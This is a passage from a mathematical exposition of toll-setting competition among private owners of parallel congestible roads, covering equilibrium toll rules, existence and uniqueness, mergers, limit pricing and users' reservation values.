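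In the second example the untolled traffic is already optimal, because neither road has a free-flow time. Any difference between the tolls therefore increases total travel time, which rises from 3/4 to 31/36. Firm 1 charges more, even though its road is better, because the steep latency of the rival road gives it a markup of 7/4. Users are far worse off than in Pigou's example, with the tolls raising their effective cost from 0.75 to about 2.92. Most of that cost is toll, since the tolls add up to A, which is now 4.

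Harks and colleagues use this network with a general slope a_2 in place of 3. The tolls are then (2a_2 + 1)/3 and (a_2 + 2)/3, and the gap between them grows without limit as a_2 increases. When a_2 is large, road 1 carries about two thirds of the traffic, although nearly all of it should go there.

### How far tolls move the traffic

In both examples the tolls bring traffic closer to an even split. The difference between each road's share and one half shrinks from 1/2 to 1/6 in the first example and from 1/4 to 1/12 in the second. The tolls reduce this difference to exactly a third of its original size for all affine latencies, as long as without tolls both roads carry traffic or, as in Pigou's example, the empty road has the same latency as the one in use.

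Write u for the untolled traffic on road 1, which is (a_2 + D)/A. Tolls reduce this traffic by (t_1 − t_2)/A, according to the routing formula. In equilibrium t_1 = A x_1 and t_2 = A x_2, so the reduction equals x_1 − x_2, or 2x_1 − 1. Hence

x_1 = u − (2x_1 − 1), which gives x_1 = (u + 1)/3 and x_1 − 1/2 = (u − 1/2)/3.

The busier road thus always has the higher toll, and the difference in tolls moves traffic two thirds of the way towards an even split. This reduces total travel time in Pigou's example, where the optimum is an even split, but increases it with latencies x and 3x, where the optimum is a split of 3/4 to 1/4.

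If road 2 would be empty without tolls, and would stay empty even if it were slightly faster, the formula for u gives a number above one, although road 1's actual untolled traffic is one. Tolls then move the traffic less than two thirds of the way to an even split. For example, with latencies x and x + 2, road 1's traffic falls from 1 to 5/6.

Harks and colleagues prove a weaker version for general convex latencies. If both roads carry traffic in the toll equilibrium, tolls never increase the traffic on the busier road or reduce it below one half. The exact factor of one third depends on the latencies being affine.

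### Reaching the equilibrium by trial and adjustment

Owners need not solve the game to arrive at these tolls. Suppose they take turns, each choosing the best reply to the toll that the other currently charges. For latencies x and 3x the replies are t_1 = (3 + t_2)/2 and t_2 = (1 + t_1)/2. Starting from a toll of zero on road 2, the tolls develop as follows:

| Round | Firm 1's toll | Firm 2's toll |
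|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.250 |
| 2 | 2.125 | 1.563 |
| 3 | 2.281 | 1.641 |
| 4 | 2.320 | 1.660 |
| Equilibrium | 2.333 | 1.667 |

Each firm's best reply has a slope of 1/2, so the reply to a toll that is off equilibrium is off by half as much. When the firms take turns, the error falls to a quarter after both have moved. If they revise at the same time, the larger of the two errors at least halves in each round.

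The tolls also converge from very high starting values, but the firms first take turns undercutting each other for all the traffic. At t_2 = 100, firm 1 takes all the traffic by charging 99. Firm 2 then takes it all by charging 96, firm 1 responds with 95, and so on. Each full round lowers each firm's toll by A, here 4, until the tolls reach the range where both roads carry traffic. The errors then shrink as before.

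In De Borger and Van Dender's model, firm 1's reply has slope β/(2(β + a_2)), which is always below 1/2 and approaches 1/2 as demand becomes fixed. Their price equilibrium is therefore also unique and stable, and the adjustment is slowest when demand is fixed.

Repeated best replies can also be used to compute equilibrium tolls on networks too complicated for formulas. Koh and Shepherd (2008), in *Tolling, Capacity Selection and Equilibrium Problems with Equilibrium Constraints*, call this the diagonalisation algorithm. It optimises one firm's toll while holding the others fixed, moves on to the next firm, and stops when the tolls barely change. They tested it on a network with 18 one-way links and six origin-destination pairs. In one test, two firms each tolled a link and drivers had no untolled alternative. The algorithm took 25 rounds to reach tolls equivalent to 531 and 506 seconds of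 travel time. A second method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the firms' first-order conditions, found nearly the same tolls in six rounds. A single owner of both links would have charged 1,000 seconds on each, the highest toll the test allowed.

Convergence depends on each firm having more influence over its own profit than its rivals have. This holds on two affine roads, where raising t_1 by one unit changes firm 1's marginal profit by −2/A, while raising t_2 by one unit changes it by only 1/A. On a general network, this condition and the concavity of profits that the convergence proofs rely on may fail, so Koh and Shepherd present both methods as heuristics.

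### When one firm commits first

In the adjustment process, each owner treats the rival's toll as fixed, even though the rival will respond. In Stackelberg competition, one owner, the leader, commits to a toll first and can exploit the response of the other, the follower.

For two roads with latency x, the leader's toll is 3/2 and the follower's is 5/4, as derived earlier from the three-stage version of the game. At these tolls the leader has 3/8 of the traffic and earns 9/16, while the follower has 5/8 and earns 25/32. Both firms earn more than when they set tolls simultaneously, but the follower gains far more because it raises its toll only half as much as the leader and so also attracts traffic. Users' effective cost rises from 3/2 to 15/8.

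The leader's toll has to be binding because, once firm 2 has set 5/4, firm 1's best reply is 9/8, below the 3/2 it announced. If firm 1 could revise its toll, the firms would return to the adjustment process and end up at (1, 1).

The same calculation works for any two affine roads that both carry traffic in the simultaneous game. Let t_1* and t_2* be the simultaneous tolls. If firm 1 leads with toll t_1, substituting firm 2's reply into the routing formula gives firm 1's traffic as (3t_1* − t_1)/(2A). Firm 1's profit peaks at t_1 = 3t_1*/2, so the leader charges 50% more than in the simultaneous game, keeps three quarters of its traffic and earns 9/8 of its former profit. The follower raises its toll by t_1*/4 and earns (t_2* + t_1*/4)²/A.

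A firm earns more by leading than by following only if it would have more than about 80 per cent of the traffic in the simultaneous game. If both roads would carry traffic without tolls, the one-third rule limits each firm's share to two thirds, so each firm wants the other to go first. A firm needs a large free-flow advantage to prefer leading. With latencies x and x + 2, for example, the owner of the faster road has a share of 5/6 in the simultaneous game and earns 1.56 as leader and 1.53 as follower.

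Shepherd and Sumalee (2008), in *A note on toll competition on private roads*, report the same pattern after varying the capacities and free-flow times of two roads. Neither firm ever prefers to lead when the free-flow times are equal, whatever the capacities. When the times differ, the faster road's owner prefers to lead, but only in a limited range of cases. They also find that when it would be better for society if a particular firm led, that firm prefers to follow.

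Pigou's example shows this conflict. If the owner of the congested road leads, it charges 1 and the other owner charges 1/2. Traffic then splits evenly, which is the social optimum. If the owner of the constant road leads, three quarters of the traffic takes the congested road, more than in the simultaneous game. It is therefore socially better for the owner of the congested road to lead, but that owner prefers to follow because it earns 9/16 as follower and 1/2 as leader.

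## Computing the equilibrium with many firms

With n firms, the users who leave link i spread over the n − 1 rival links, rather than all moving to the same link as they do with two firms. The delay they cause depends on the slopes of all the rival links. For affine latencies, one number per firm is enough to describe this effect, and the equilibrium follows from a system of linear equations. Demand is again fixed at one unit, and all slopes are positive unless stated otherwise.

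### The toll rule

Firm i takes the other tolls as given and foresees where the traffic will settle. If every link carries traffic, the firm's problem is to maximise t_i x_i subject to two constraints:

- t_j + a_j x_j + b_j = K on every link j, and
- Σ x_j = 1.

Harks and colleagues solve this problem with Lagrange multipliers for general convex latencies. For affine ones, substitution is enough.

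1. Each rival carries x_j = (K − t_j − b_j)/a_j, and together the rivals carry 1 − x_i.
2. Let s_i = 1/(Σ 1/a_j), where the sum runs over all links except i. Adding up the rivals' traffic and solving for K gives K = s_i(1 − x_i) + Σ (s_i/a_j)(t_j + b_j), with the sum again over the rivals. For every extra unit of traffic on link i, K therefore falls by s_i.
3. Firm i's toll is t_i = K − b_i − a_i x_i. This equals M_i − (a_i + s_i)x_i, where M_i = s_i + Σ (s_i/a_j)(t_j + b_j) − b_i does not depend on anything firm i does.
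4. Profit is therefore M_i x_i − (a_i + s_i)x_i², a parabola that peaks at x_i = M_i/(2(a_i + s_i)). At the peak the toll is M_i/2, which is the same as

t_i = (a_i + s_i) x_i.

The number s_i is the combined slope of the rivals' links. If a small amount of traffic ε leaves link i, it spreads over the rivals' links so that their effective costs stay equal. Link j receives a share proportional to 1/a_j, and travel time rises by s_i ε on every rival link. Firm i's rivals therefore affect its profit exactly as a single link with slope s_i would. Two rivals with slope 1 have a combined slope of 1/2, and two with slopes 1 and 3 have a combined slope of 3/4. The combined slope of two or more rivals is below the lowest of their slopes, and each additional rival reduces it.

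The same formula gives the combined resistance of resistors connected in parallel. Musacchio (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in a Network Pricing Game*, represents the toll game as a circuit in which traffic is the current, the slopes are resistances and a firm's profit is electrical power. Under the toll rule, profit is (a_i + s_i)x_i², which is the power dissipated when a current x_i flows through a resistance of a_i + s_i.

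As with two firms, the toll is the marginal-cost toll a_i x_i plus a markup, which is now s_i x_i. With one rival, s_i is that rival's slope, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If a rival link with constant latency carries traffic, s_i and the markup are zero, as in Knight's case.

M_i is the toll at which link i would lose its last user, so the firm charges half of that toll, just as it did against a single rival. The weights s_i/a_j add up to one, so M_i equals s_i plus the weighted average of toll plus free-flow time across the rivals, minus firm i's own free-flow time. If all rivals raise their tolls by 1, M_i rises by 1 and firm i raises its toll by 1/2. Trial and adjustment therefore works with any number of firms. As long as all links carry traffic, the largest error at least halves each time the firms revise their tolls together.

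### How much the markup matters

The size of the markup depends on how much of the network's total width the firm owns. Take 1/a_i as the width of link i, since it is the amount of extra traffic the link absorbs when its travel time rises by one unit. If w_i is the link's share of the total width of all links, the toll rule becomes

t_i = a_i x_i / (1 − w_i).

An owner with a tenth of the total width charges 11% more than the marginal-cost toll, and an owner with half of it charges double. Of the two roads with latencies x and 3x, the first has three quarters of the width, so its owner charges four times the marginal-cost toll. The owner of the second charges a third more than the marginal-cost toll.

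Large differences in width therefore push traffic off the widest link. With three separately owned links of latency x, 3x and 3x, the best split puts 60% of the traffic on the widest link, and users choose this split when there are no tolls. In the toll equilibrium, the widest link's owner charges 1.23 and the other two firms charge 0.95 each, and the widest link's share drops to 49%.

When n links are identical, each carries 1/n of the traffic and has 1/n of the total width. The marginal-cost toll is a/n, and the equilibrium toll is a/(n − 1). With a = 1, three firms each charge 1/2 instead of 1/3, and ten firms each charge 1/9 instead of 1/10.

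These tolls fall because each new link adds both a competitor and road space. To separate the two effects, suppose that a road of slope α is divided lengthwise into n equal lanes with separate owners, so that each lane has slope nα. The marginal-cost toll is α for any n, while the equilibrium toll is nα/(n − 1), which is 2α with two owners, 1.5α with three and 1.11α with ten. As the number of owners grows, the equilibrium toll approaches the marginal-cost toll rather than zero, which is the toll under Bertrand competition on roads that never congest.

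### An untolled network with steeper links

Substituting the toll rule into the condition that effective costs are equal gives

(2a_i + s_i) x_i + b_i = K on every link.

This is the Wardrop condition for a network without tolls in which link i has slope 2a_i + s_i and its original free-flow time. The same calculation therefore gives all three traffic patterns, using slope a_i without tolls, 2a_i at the social optimum and 2a_i + s_i with competing firms.

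The traffic in a toll equilibrium minimises total travel time plus Σ ½ s_i x_i², a sum that comes entirely from the markups. The markups leave the optimal traffic unchanged only when s_i x_i is the same on every link, as it is when all links are identical.

To compute the equilibrium, one solves n + 1 linear equations for the n traffic levels and K. The equations are the n conditions above together with Σ x_i = 1. They are simple enough to solve directly:

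1. Add up all the values 1/a_j to get S, and set s_i = 1/(S − 1/a_i) for each link.
2. Set g_i = 2a_i + s_i, the slope in the steeper network.
3. Compute K = (1 + Σ b_i/g_i) / Σ 1/g_i.
4. The traffic on link i is x_i = (K − b_i)/g_i, and its toll is t_i = (a_i + s_i)x_i.

If step 4 gives a link zero or negative traffic, the assumption that every link is in use was wrong. The combined slopes also need recalculating, because an empty link doesn't absorb any of the traffic that a small toll increase drives away.

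### Three links in numbers

Suppose that three firms own links with latencies x, x and x + 1/4. The latencies of each firm's two rivals have slope 1, so every s_i is 1/2 and every g_i is 5/2. Step 3 gives K = (1 + 1/10)/(6/5) = 11/12. The traffic is 11/30 on each of the first two links and 4/15 on the third. Multiplying these by a_i + s_i = 3/2 gives tolls of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.40.

These tolls are best replies. Given the other firms' tolls, firm 3 loses its last user at a toll of M_3 = 1/2 + 0.55 − 1/4 = 0.80, and its best toll is half of this, 0.40. For firm 1, the average of the rivals' toll plus free-flow time is (0.55 + 0.65)/2 = 0.60, so M_1 = 1.10 and the best toll is 0.55.

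| | Slope used | Traffic on links 1 and 2 (each) | Traffic on link 3 | Total travel time | Effective cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tolls | 1 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.4167 | 0.417 |
| Marginal-cost tolls (social optimum) | 2 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.4063 | 0.750 |
| Competing firms | 2.5 | 0.367 | 0.267 | 0.4067 | 0.917 |

When all slopes are equal and there are no tolls, the difference in traffic between two links is the difference in their free-flow times divided by the slope. Here, each of the faster links carries 0.25 more traffic than the slow one. Total travel time is lowest when this difference is half as large, 0.125. Competing firms reduce it to 0.1, which leaves the fast links slightly underused, but total travel time is still within about 0.1% of the minimum. However, users' effective cost is more than twice as high as without tolls.

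### Why an equilibrium exists

The toll rule describes any equilibrium in which every link is used, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. An equilibrium can fail to exist when a firm's profit has two separate peaks, because a small change in a rival's toll can make the firm jump from one peak to the other, skipping the tolls at which the firms' choices would have been consistent. Harks and colleagues prove existence for affine latencies by showing that such jumps cannot happen.

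With all other tolls fixed, firm i may have all the traffic when its toll is low, and its profit then rises one for one with the toll. As the toll goes up, users start moving to other links, and a rival link that has begun to carry traffic stays in use as the toll rises further. Between the tolls at which new links come into use, traffic on link i falls linearly with the toll, so profit follows a downward-opening parabola.

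The critical points are the tolls at which a rival's link comes into use. The slope of firm i's profit curve is x_i − t_i/(a_i + s_i), where s_i now combines only the rivals in use. Traffic does not jump when a new link comes into use, but s_i drops because users have one more alternative. The firm then loses users faster as it raises its toll, so the slope of its profit curve drops. Harks and colleagues check this drop by comparing the derivatives on both sides of the entry point.

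In the three-link network, for instance, suppose that firm 2 charges 1.5 and firm 3 charges 1.75, so that their links cost 1.5 and 2 when empty. Firm 1's profit then behaves as follows:

| Firm 1's toll | Links in use | Slope of firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 and 2 | falls from 0.75 to −0.25 |
| 1.5 to 2.25 | 1, 2 and 3 | falls from −0.5 to −1.5 |
| above 2.25 | 2 and 3 | 0 |

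The slope of the profit curve drops from 1 to 0.75 when link 2 comes into use and from −0.25 to −0.5 when link 3 does. Profit therefore has a single peak, at a toll of 1.25. The curve is concave for tolls below 2.25, where link 1 loses its last user, and flat at zero beyond that. Because the slope rises at 2.25, profit is not concave over all tolls, and the usual existence theorem for concave games does not apply directly. But no toll in the flat part can be a best reply if the firm can earn a positive profit.

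The rest of the proof relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for showing that games have equilibria.

1. The theorem needs a bounded set of possible tolls, so suppose that no firm may charge more than some ceiling c.
2. Given the others' tolls, firm i's best replies form a convex set, which means that any toll between two best replies is also one. If the firm can earn a profit, this follows from the concave part of the curve. If it can't, all tolls earn zero and are equally good.
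3. Profit varies continuously with the tolls. Hence if a sequence of toll vectors converges, and best replies to them converge too, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the tolls.
4. Under these conditions, Kakutani's theorem guarantees a toll vector in which every toll is a best reply to the others.

When every link carries traffic in equilibrium, a high enough ceiling does not affect the tolls. No link can carry more than one unit of traffic, so the toll rule gives firm i a toll of at most a_i + s_i. If c exceeds this value for every firm, no toll reaches the ceiling. Profit is concave until traffic falls to zero, so no firm would gain from a higher toll even without the ceiling.

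Acemoglu and Ozdaglar also use Kakutani's theorem to prove existence, but for a different set of cases. Their proof requires latencies of the form a_i x, with no free-flow time, and allows a reservation value, slopes of zero and firms that own several links. They do not need the theorem when two different firms each own a link that never congests, because the Bertrand outcome is then an equilibrium. In the remaining cases, they show that a firm that can earn a profit has exactly one best reply.

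Neither proof extends to latencies that curve upwards. *Network Pricing* (Correa, Guzmán et al., 2020) describes parallel links with affine latencies as the only case with a proof that an equilibrium exists.

### Why there is only one

Uniqueness also requires the assumption that every link carries traffic when there are no tolls. Harks and colleagues consider this a mild restriction, since a road that nobody uses when it is free is unlikely to become a toll road. The assumption holds exactly when the effective cost in the untolled equilibrium, computed over all the links, exceeds every free-flow time. In the three-link example, this cost is 5/12 and the largest free-flow time is 1/4, so the assumption holds.

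The first step is to show that every link then also carries traffic in any toll equilibrium. If firm i charged nothing, it would have at least its untolled traffic, because other firms' tolls never drive users away from its link. It would keep some of this traffic at a small enough positive toll, so it can always make a positive profit. Its equilibrium profit must therefore be positive, so its toll and traffic are too.

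Since all links are in use, every equilibrium satisfies the toll rule with the same values of s_i. Now suppose that there were two equilibria, with tolls t and t′ and traffic x and x′. As shown earlier, any two toll vectors and their Wardrop traffic satisfy

Σ (t_j − t_j′)(x_j − x_j′) ≤ 0.

By the toll rule, t_j − t_j′ equals (a_j + s_j)(x_j − x_j′). The left-hand side is therefore Σ (a_j + s_j)(x_j − x_j′)², a sum of squares with positive weights. It can't be negative, so it is zero, and the two equilibria have the same traffic and tolls. The argument works because users move away from links whose tolls rise, whereas a firm wants to charge more only if it has more traffic.

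The proof also shows that the four-step recipe gives the equilibrium. An equilibrium exists and solves the linear system, which has only one solution, so there is no need to check separately for profitable deviations. This shortcut depends on every link being used when there are no tolls. Otherwise, there can be a whole range of equilibria.

### Firms that own several links

A firm with several links has to consider what a toll cut on one of them does to the revenue from the others. Suppose that the firm's links carry X units of traffic in total, and let s be the combined slope of all links that belong to other firms. To draw a small amount of traffic ε from its rivals onto link i, the firm has to match a fall of sε in the effective cost of the rivals' links. It must lower the toll by sε for all X of its users, wherever they travel. The x_i users of link i also meet an extra delay of a_i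 ε, for which the firm has to compensate them with a further cut. The gain is t_i ε, and setting it equal to the loss gives

t_i = a_i x_i + sX.

Acemoglu and Ozdaglar derive this rule for general convex latencies. When the latencies include free-flow times, the combined slope s excludes any rival link that is empty. When users have a reservation value R, the toll can't exceed the level that raises the effective cost to R.

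The markup sX is the same on all of the firm's links, so the tolls on them differ only in their marginal-cost parts. The firm therefore divides its traffic between its links as a planner would divide the same amount. Distortions arise only between firms, so a monopolist who owns every link chooses the optimal split.

An owner may also leave a link idle. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar give an example in which one firm owns a link with latency zero and another with latency ax, for some positive a, while its rival owns a link with latency x. In equilibrium the first firm charges 2/3 on the link that never congests and keeps its other link empty by charging at least as much there. The rival charges 1/3 and has a third of the traffic. The first firm gains nothing by using its second link, because it would have to charge a lower toll there to make up for the delay. A firm leaves no link idle if all its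 links congest and none has a free-flow time. Moving a few users from a busy link to an empty one then reduces delay on the busy link, which lets the firm raise its toll there.

### A merger

The rule for multiple links shows what happens when competitors merge. When three separate firms each have one link with latency x, each firm charges 1/2 and carries a third of the traffic. If firms 1 and 2 merge, their only rival link has slope 1, so the merged firm sets the toll t_i = x_i + X on each of its links. Firm 3 still has two rival links with a combined slope of 1/2, so its rule remains t_3 = (3/2)x_3.

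By symmetry the merged firm's links carry equal traffic, so X = 2x_1 and its toll is 3x_1. Equal effective costs require 4x_1 = (5/2)x_3, and total traffic requires 2x_1 + x_3 = 1. The solution is x_1 = 5/18 and x_3 = 4/9.

| | Before the merger, each link | After: links 1 and 2 (each) | After: link 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal-cost part of toll | 1/3 | 5/18 | 4/9 |
| Markup | 1/6 | 5/9 | 2/9 |
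| Toll | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| Traffic | 1/3 | 5/18 | 4/9 |
| Effective cost | 5/6 | 10/9 | 10/9 |
| Profit per link | 0.167 | 0.231 | 0.296 |

The merged firm charges more because some of the users who leave link 1 when its toll rises move to link 2, which the firm now also owns. Firm 3 responds by raising its toll, although its costs and links have not changed. Its profit rises by 78%, compared with 39% for the merging firms, because it raises its toll by less and so also gains traffic. Each of the three firms would therefore prefer the other two to merge.

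The two merged links have equal free-flow times, so together they are equivalent to a single road with slope 1/2. The two-firm formulas for slopes 1/2 and 1 give the same tolls of 5/6 and 2/3.

Users pay higher tolls, and traffic no longer splits evenly, which increases total travel time from 0.333 to 0.352. The harm is much smaller when many competitors remain. If the owners of two of ten identical links merge, the merged firm raises its tolls by about 7% and the others raise theirs by about 1%, compared with 67% and 33% when two of three merge.

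## Checking a candidate equilibrium: unused links, users who stay home, and games with no equilibrium

The toll rule comes from setting the slope of each firm's profit to zero. This assumes that the set of links in use is known, that everyone travels, and that a flat point on a profit curve is its highest point. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the equations usually still have a solution, but it is not an equilibrium.

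### A third firm on the margin

Harks and colleagues give an example in which the set of links in use is hard to guess. Demand is fixed, and three firms each own one link, with latencies x, x and x/2 + 6/5. Without tolls, the first two links share the traffic, every trip takes 1/2, and link 3 is empty, so the uniqueness proof does not apply.

Applying the four-step recipe to all three links gives K = 1.181 and traffic of 0.506, 0.506 and −0.0125. Traffic can't be negative, so we drop link 3 and use the two-firm formulas, which give tolls of (1, 1) and an effective cost of 3/2. But an empty link 3 has a travel time of 6/5, so firm 3 could charge 0.15, attract 15% of the traffic and make a profit. Neither candidate is an equilibrium, because firm 3 gets no traffic if firms 1 and 2 take its link into account but can enter if they ignore it.

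The true equilibria lie between these two cases, with an effective cost of 6/5. Any higher cost would draw users to link 3. On the other two links K = (1 + t_1 + t_2)/2, so the tolls add up to 7/5. For example, firms 1 and 2 might each charge 0.7 and carry half the traffic, while firm 3 charges nothing and carries none.

To check this candidate, one has to examine each firm's profit curve on both sides of its toll. The slope of the curve is x_i − t_i/(a_i + s_i), where s_i is the combined slope of the rival links in use. For firm 1 at a toll of 0.7:

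- Just below 0.7, only link 2 competes, so s_1 = 1 and the slope is 0.5 − 0.7/2 = 0.15. Cutting the toll lowers profit.
- Just above 0.7, link 3 competes as well, so s_1 = 1/3 and the slope is 0.5 − 0.7/(4/3) = −0.025. Raising the toll also lowers profit.

The profit curve peaks at a kink at 0.7. Setting the slope to zero cannot find this peak, because the slope jumps from positive to negative there without being zero. With affine latencies, a firm's profit curve is concave as long as the firm has traffic, so the slopes on either side of the kink are enough to show that no other toll is better.

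The same test works for unequal tolls. On the line t_1 + t_2 = 7/5, firm 1's traffic is 6/5 − t_1. The slope on the left is at least zero if t_1 is at most 4/5, and the slope on the right is at most zero if t_1 is at least 24/35. The same limits apply to t_2. Together they leave a continuum of equilibria:

t_1 + t_2 = 7/5, with t_1 between 24/35 and 5/7, and t_3 = 0.

In decimals, the tolls of firms 1 and 2 each lie between about 0.686 and 0.714. Firm 3's toll has to be zero. If it were positive, firms 1 and 2 would gain by raising their tolls a little, because they could do so without losing anyone to link 3. The effective cost would then exceed 6/5, and firm 3 could attract traffic by cutting its toll.

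### How two firms keep out a third

Firms 1 and 2 don't need an agreement to keep firm 3 out. If firm 1 raises its toll from 0.7 to 0.74, some of its users move to link 2 and others to link 3. Its traffic falls to 0.47 and its profit from 0.350 to 0.348. Without link 3, firm 1's traffic would fall only to 0.48 and its profit would rise to 0.355. Link 3 therefore keeps tolls lower and reduces users' effective cost from 3/2 to 6/5, even though it carries no traffic and earns its owner nothing.

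Economists call this limit pricing: setting a price just low enough to keep a rival out. In *Non-Supermodular Price-Setting Games*, Cumbul and Virág (2014) find the same pattern when goods are imperfect substitutes. In their numerical example, two firms have a unit cost of 15 and a third has a unit cost of 23.2. Solving the equations with all three firms gives the third a negative output. Solving them without the third gives prices of 20 each, but the third firm could then make a profit, because it could sell at prices up to 23.33. In equilibrium, the two lower-cost firms' prices add up to 39.6, and each is between 19.69 and 19.91.

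Cumbul and Virág distinguish this from predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost now to make a profit once its rivals have gone. Here the active firms charge more than their costs, and each sets its price as a best reply to the others' current prices.

*Multilateral limit pricing in price-setting games* (Cumbul and Virág, 2018), the published version of the paper, shows that the continuum requires at least two active firms and at least one that is kept out. If a single firm keeps out its rivals, its price is unique, as in the toll game with latencies x and x + 4, where the tolls were (3, 0).

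In the three-link example, the two active firms disagree about which equilibrium is best. Firm 1's profit is t_1(6/5 − t_1), which falls as t_1 rises above 3/5, so each firm prefers to have the lower toll. Their combined profit, 6/5 minus total travel time, is highest when the tolls are equal. Users are indifferent because their effective cost is 6/5 in every equilibrium. In Cumbul and Virág's model, the firms have the same preferences as here, but consumers prefer unequal prices because they can buy more of the cheaper good.

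The equilibrium that the firms reach by trial and adjustment depends on where they start. Suppose firm 3 keeps its toll at zero and the other two take turns adjusting theirs, with firm 1 moving first. If firm 2 starts at a toll of 0, their tolls end up at (0.692, 0.708). If it starts at 1, they end up at (0.711, 0.689). Near the equilibria, a firm's best reply falls as its rival's toll rises, because only the sum of the two tolls determines whether link 3 comes into use. Many standard uniqueness proofs for price competition assume that best replies always rise with rivals' prices, and Cumbul and Virág's main point is that this assumption can fail once some firms are inactive.

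### When the margin matters

Whether a game has such a continuum depends on how attractive the marginal link is. If the third latency is x/2 + b_3, the free-flow time b_3 determines the outcome:

| Free-flow time of link 3 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 7/6 | Unique, and all three links carry traffic |
| Between 7/6 and 3/2 | A continuum with t_1 + t_2 = 2b_3 − 1, and link 3 is empty |
| 3/2 or more | Tolls of (1, 1) on the first two links, and link 3 is empty |

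Without tolls, link 3 is empty once b_3 reaches 1/2, but the equilibrium with tolls is still unique for b_3 between 1/2 and 7/6. The condition in the uniqueness proof, that every link carries traffic without tolls, is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

The slope of link 3 matters too. Harks and colleagues keep the link's free-flow time at 6/5 and vary its slope. Firm 3 earns nothing in any equilibrium if the slope is at most 2/3, but above that the equilibrium is unique and, surprisingly, firm 3 makes a profit. With a slope of 2, for instance, firm 3 charges 0.057 and has 2.3% of the traffic, while the other two firms charge 0.81 each.

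A firm can therefore earn more with a road that congests more easily. The wider road would take many users from firms 1 and 2 if it came into use, so they keep their tolls low enough to prevent that. A narrow road takes few users, so the other two firms earn more by charging higher tolls and letting it come into use. Firm 3 gains only about 0.001 in this example, but users' effective cost rises from 1.2 to 1.3.

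### Users who stay home

Staying at home can be a marginal alternative in the same way. Suppose two separately owned roads each have latency x and users have a reservation value R. With fixed demand, the tolls are (1, 1) and the effective cost is 3/2. If R is less than 3/2, nobody would travel at that cost, so these tolls and traffic cannot be an equilibrium.

If R is low, the firms do not compete, and each is a local monopoly. Each road fills until its effective cost reaches R, so its traffic is R − t_i whatever the other firm charges. Profit is t_i(R − t_i), which is highest at a toll of R/2. Each road then carries R/2, for a total of R, and the remaining 1 − R users stay at home. This is possible only if R is at most 1.

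When R is between 1 and 3/2, neither calculation works. Local monopolies would need more than one unit of traffic, and ordinary competition would raise the effective cost above R. In equilibrium everyone travels and the effective cost is exactly R. Traffic on each road is then R − t_i, and since total traffic is one, the tolls add up to 2R − 1. The two slopes of firm i's profit give the remaining conditions:

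- If the firm cuts its toll, it wins users from the other road. The slope on the left is x_i − t_i/2, or R − 3t_i/2, which is at least zero if t_i ≤ 2R/3.
- If the firm raises its toll, the users it loses stay at home. They do not slow down the other road, so the effective cost remains R and the firm loses users twice as fast. The slope on the right is x_i − t_i, or R − 2t_i, which is at most zero if t_i ≥ R/2.

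The result is three regimes:

| | R up to 1 | R between 1 and 3/2 | R of 3/2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolls | R/2 each | Sum to 2R − 1, each between R/2 and 2R/3 | 1 each |
| Traffic on each road | R/2 | R − t_i | 1/2 |
| Users who stay home | 1 − R | 0 | 0 |
| Effective cost | R | R | 3/2 |
| Net benefit per user | 0 | 0 | R − 3/2 |

At R = 1.2, for example, the tolls add up to 1.4 and each can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. If both firms charge 0.7, each carries half the traffic and earns 0.35. Each firm's profit curve then has a slope of 0.15 just below 0.7 and −0.2 just above it. If firm 1 charges 0.6 and firm 2 charges 0.8, at the ends of the range, they carry 0.6 and 0.4 of the traffic and earn 0.36 and 0.32. Total travel time is 0.50 with the equal tolls and 0.52 with the unequal ones. The tolls can vary most when R = 1.2. At R = 1.1, each must lie between 0.55 and 0.65.

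The case R = 1.2 closely resembles the example with a third firm. Staying at home is equivalent to taking a toll-free link with a constant latency of 1.2, and firm 3's link also had a toll of zero and a free-flow time of 1.2. In both cases the tolls add up to 7/5. The range is wider here because staying at home never becomes congested, so a firm that raises its toll loses users faster, and the kink in its profit curve is sharper.

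These results match general bounds that Acemoglu and Ozdaglar derive for links with no free-flow time. If the effective cost equals R in equilibrium, a firm that owns a single link charges at least the marginal-cost toll and at most the toll given by the toll rule:

a_i x_i ≤ t_i ≤ (a_i + s_i)x_i.

On the two roads with latency x, this means that x_i ≤ t_i ≤ 2x_i. Substituting x_i = R − t_i gives R/2 ≤ t_i ≤ 2R/3, as before. At the lower bound, the firm behaves as if all the users it might lose would stay home, and at the upper bound, as if they would all take the other road.

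### The same kink in Hotelling's model

The three regimes also appear in the Hotelling model of competition between two shops. Customers are spread evenly along a street with a shop at each end, and each customer buys from the shop with the lower total of price and transport cost. If the street has length 1 and transport costs 1 per unit of distance, the number of customers at each shop depends on the prices exactly as traffic on the two roads depends on the tolls, so the equilibrium prices equal the equilibrium tolls.

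Mérel and Sexton (2011) study this model in *Kinked-Demand Equilibria and Weak Duopoly in the Hotelling Model of Horizontal Differentiation* and find that equilibria with unequal prices exist for a fairly wide range of markets. They also find that in the middle regime the price can fall as transport costs rise, even though higher transport costs weaken competition.

On two roads with latency ax, the equivalent is a toll that falls as the roads become more congested. With equal tolls, the three regimes give:

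- a toll of a if the slope a is at most 2R/3
- a toll of R − a/2 if a is between 2R/3 and R
- a toll of R/2 if a is at least R.

For R = 1.2, the toll rises with the slope until both equal 0.8. It then falls to 0.6 as the slope rises to 1.2, and stays at 0.6 for larger slopes. When the slope is between 0.8 and 1.2, users face the highest effective cost they will accept, so the toll must fall by the amount of any extra delay.

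The continuum depends on all users having the same reservation value. Mérel and Sexton show that the kink disappears, and the equilibrium becomes unique, if each customer buys gradually less as the price rises.

### Curved latencies and games with no equilibrium

In the examples so far, the first-order conditions gave a wrong answer, but an equilibrium existed. With latencies that curve upwards, there may be no equilibrium. Harks and colleagues show this with fixed demand and two roads, one with latency x² and the other with zero latency.

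The toll rule still applies if we replace each slope with the rate at which latency rises at the equilibrium traffic, which is 2x_1 on the first road and zero on the second. The tolls are then t_1 = 2x_1² and t_2 = 2x_1(1 − x_1). Setting the effective costs equal gives x_1 = 0.4 and tolls of 0.32 and 0.48. Both roads carry traffic, neither toll is negative, and each firm's profit curve has zero slope and bends downwards at its toll, so these checks reveal no problem.

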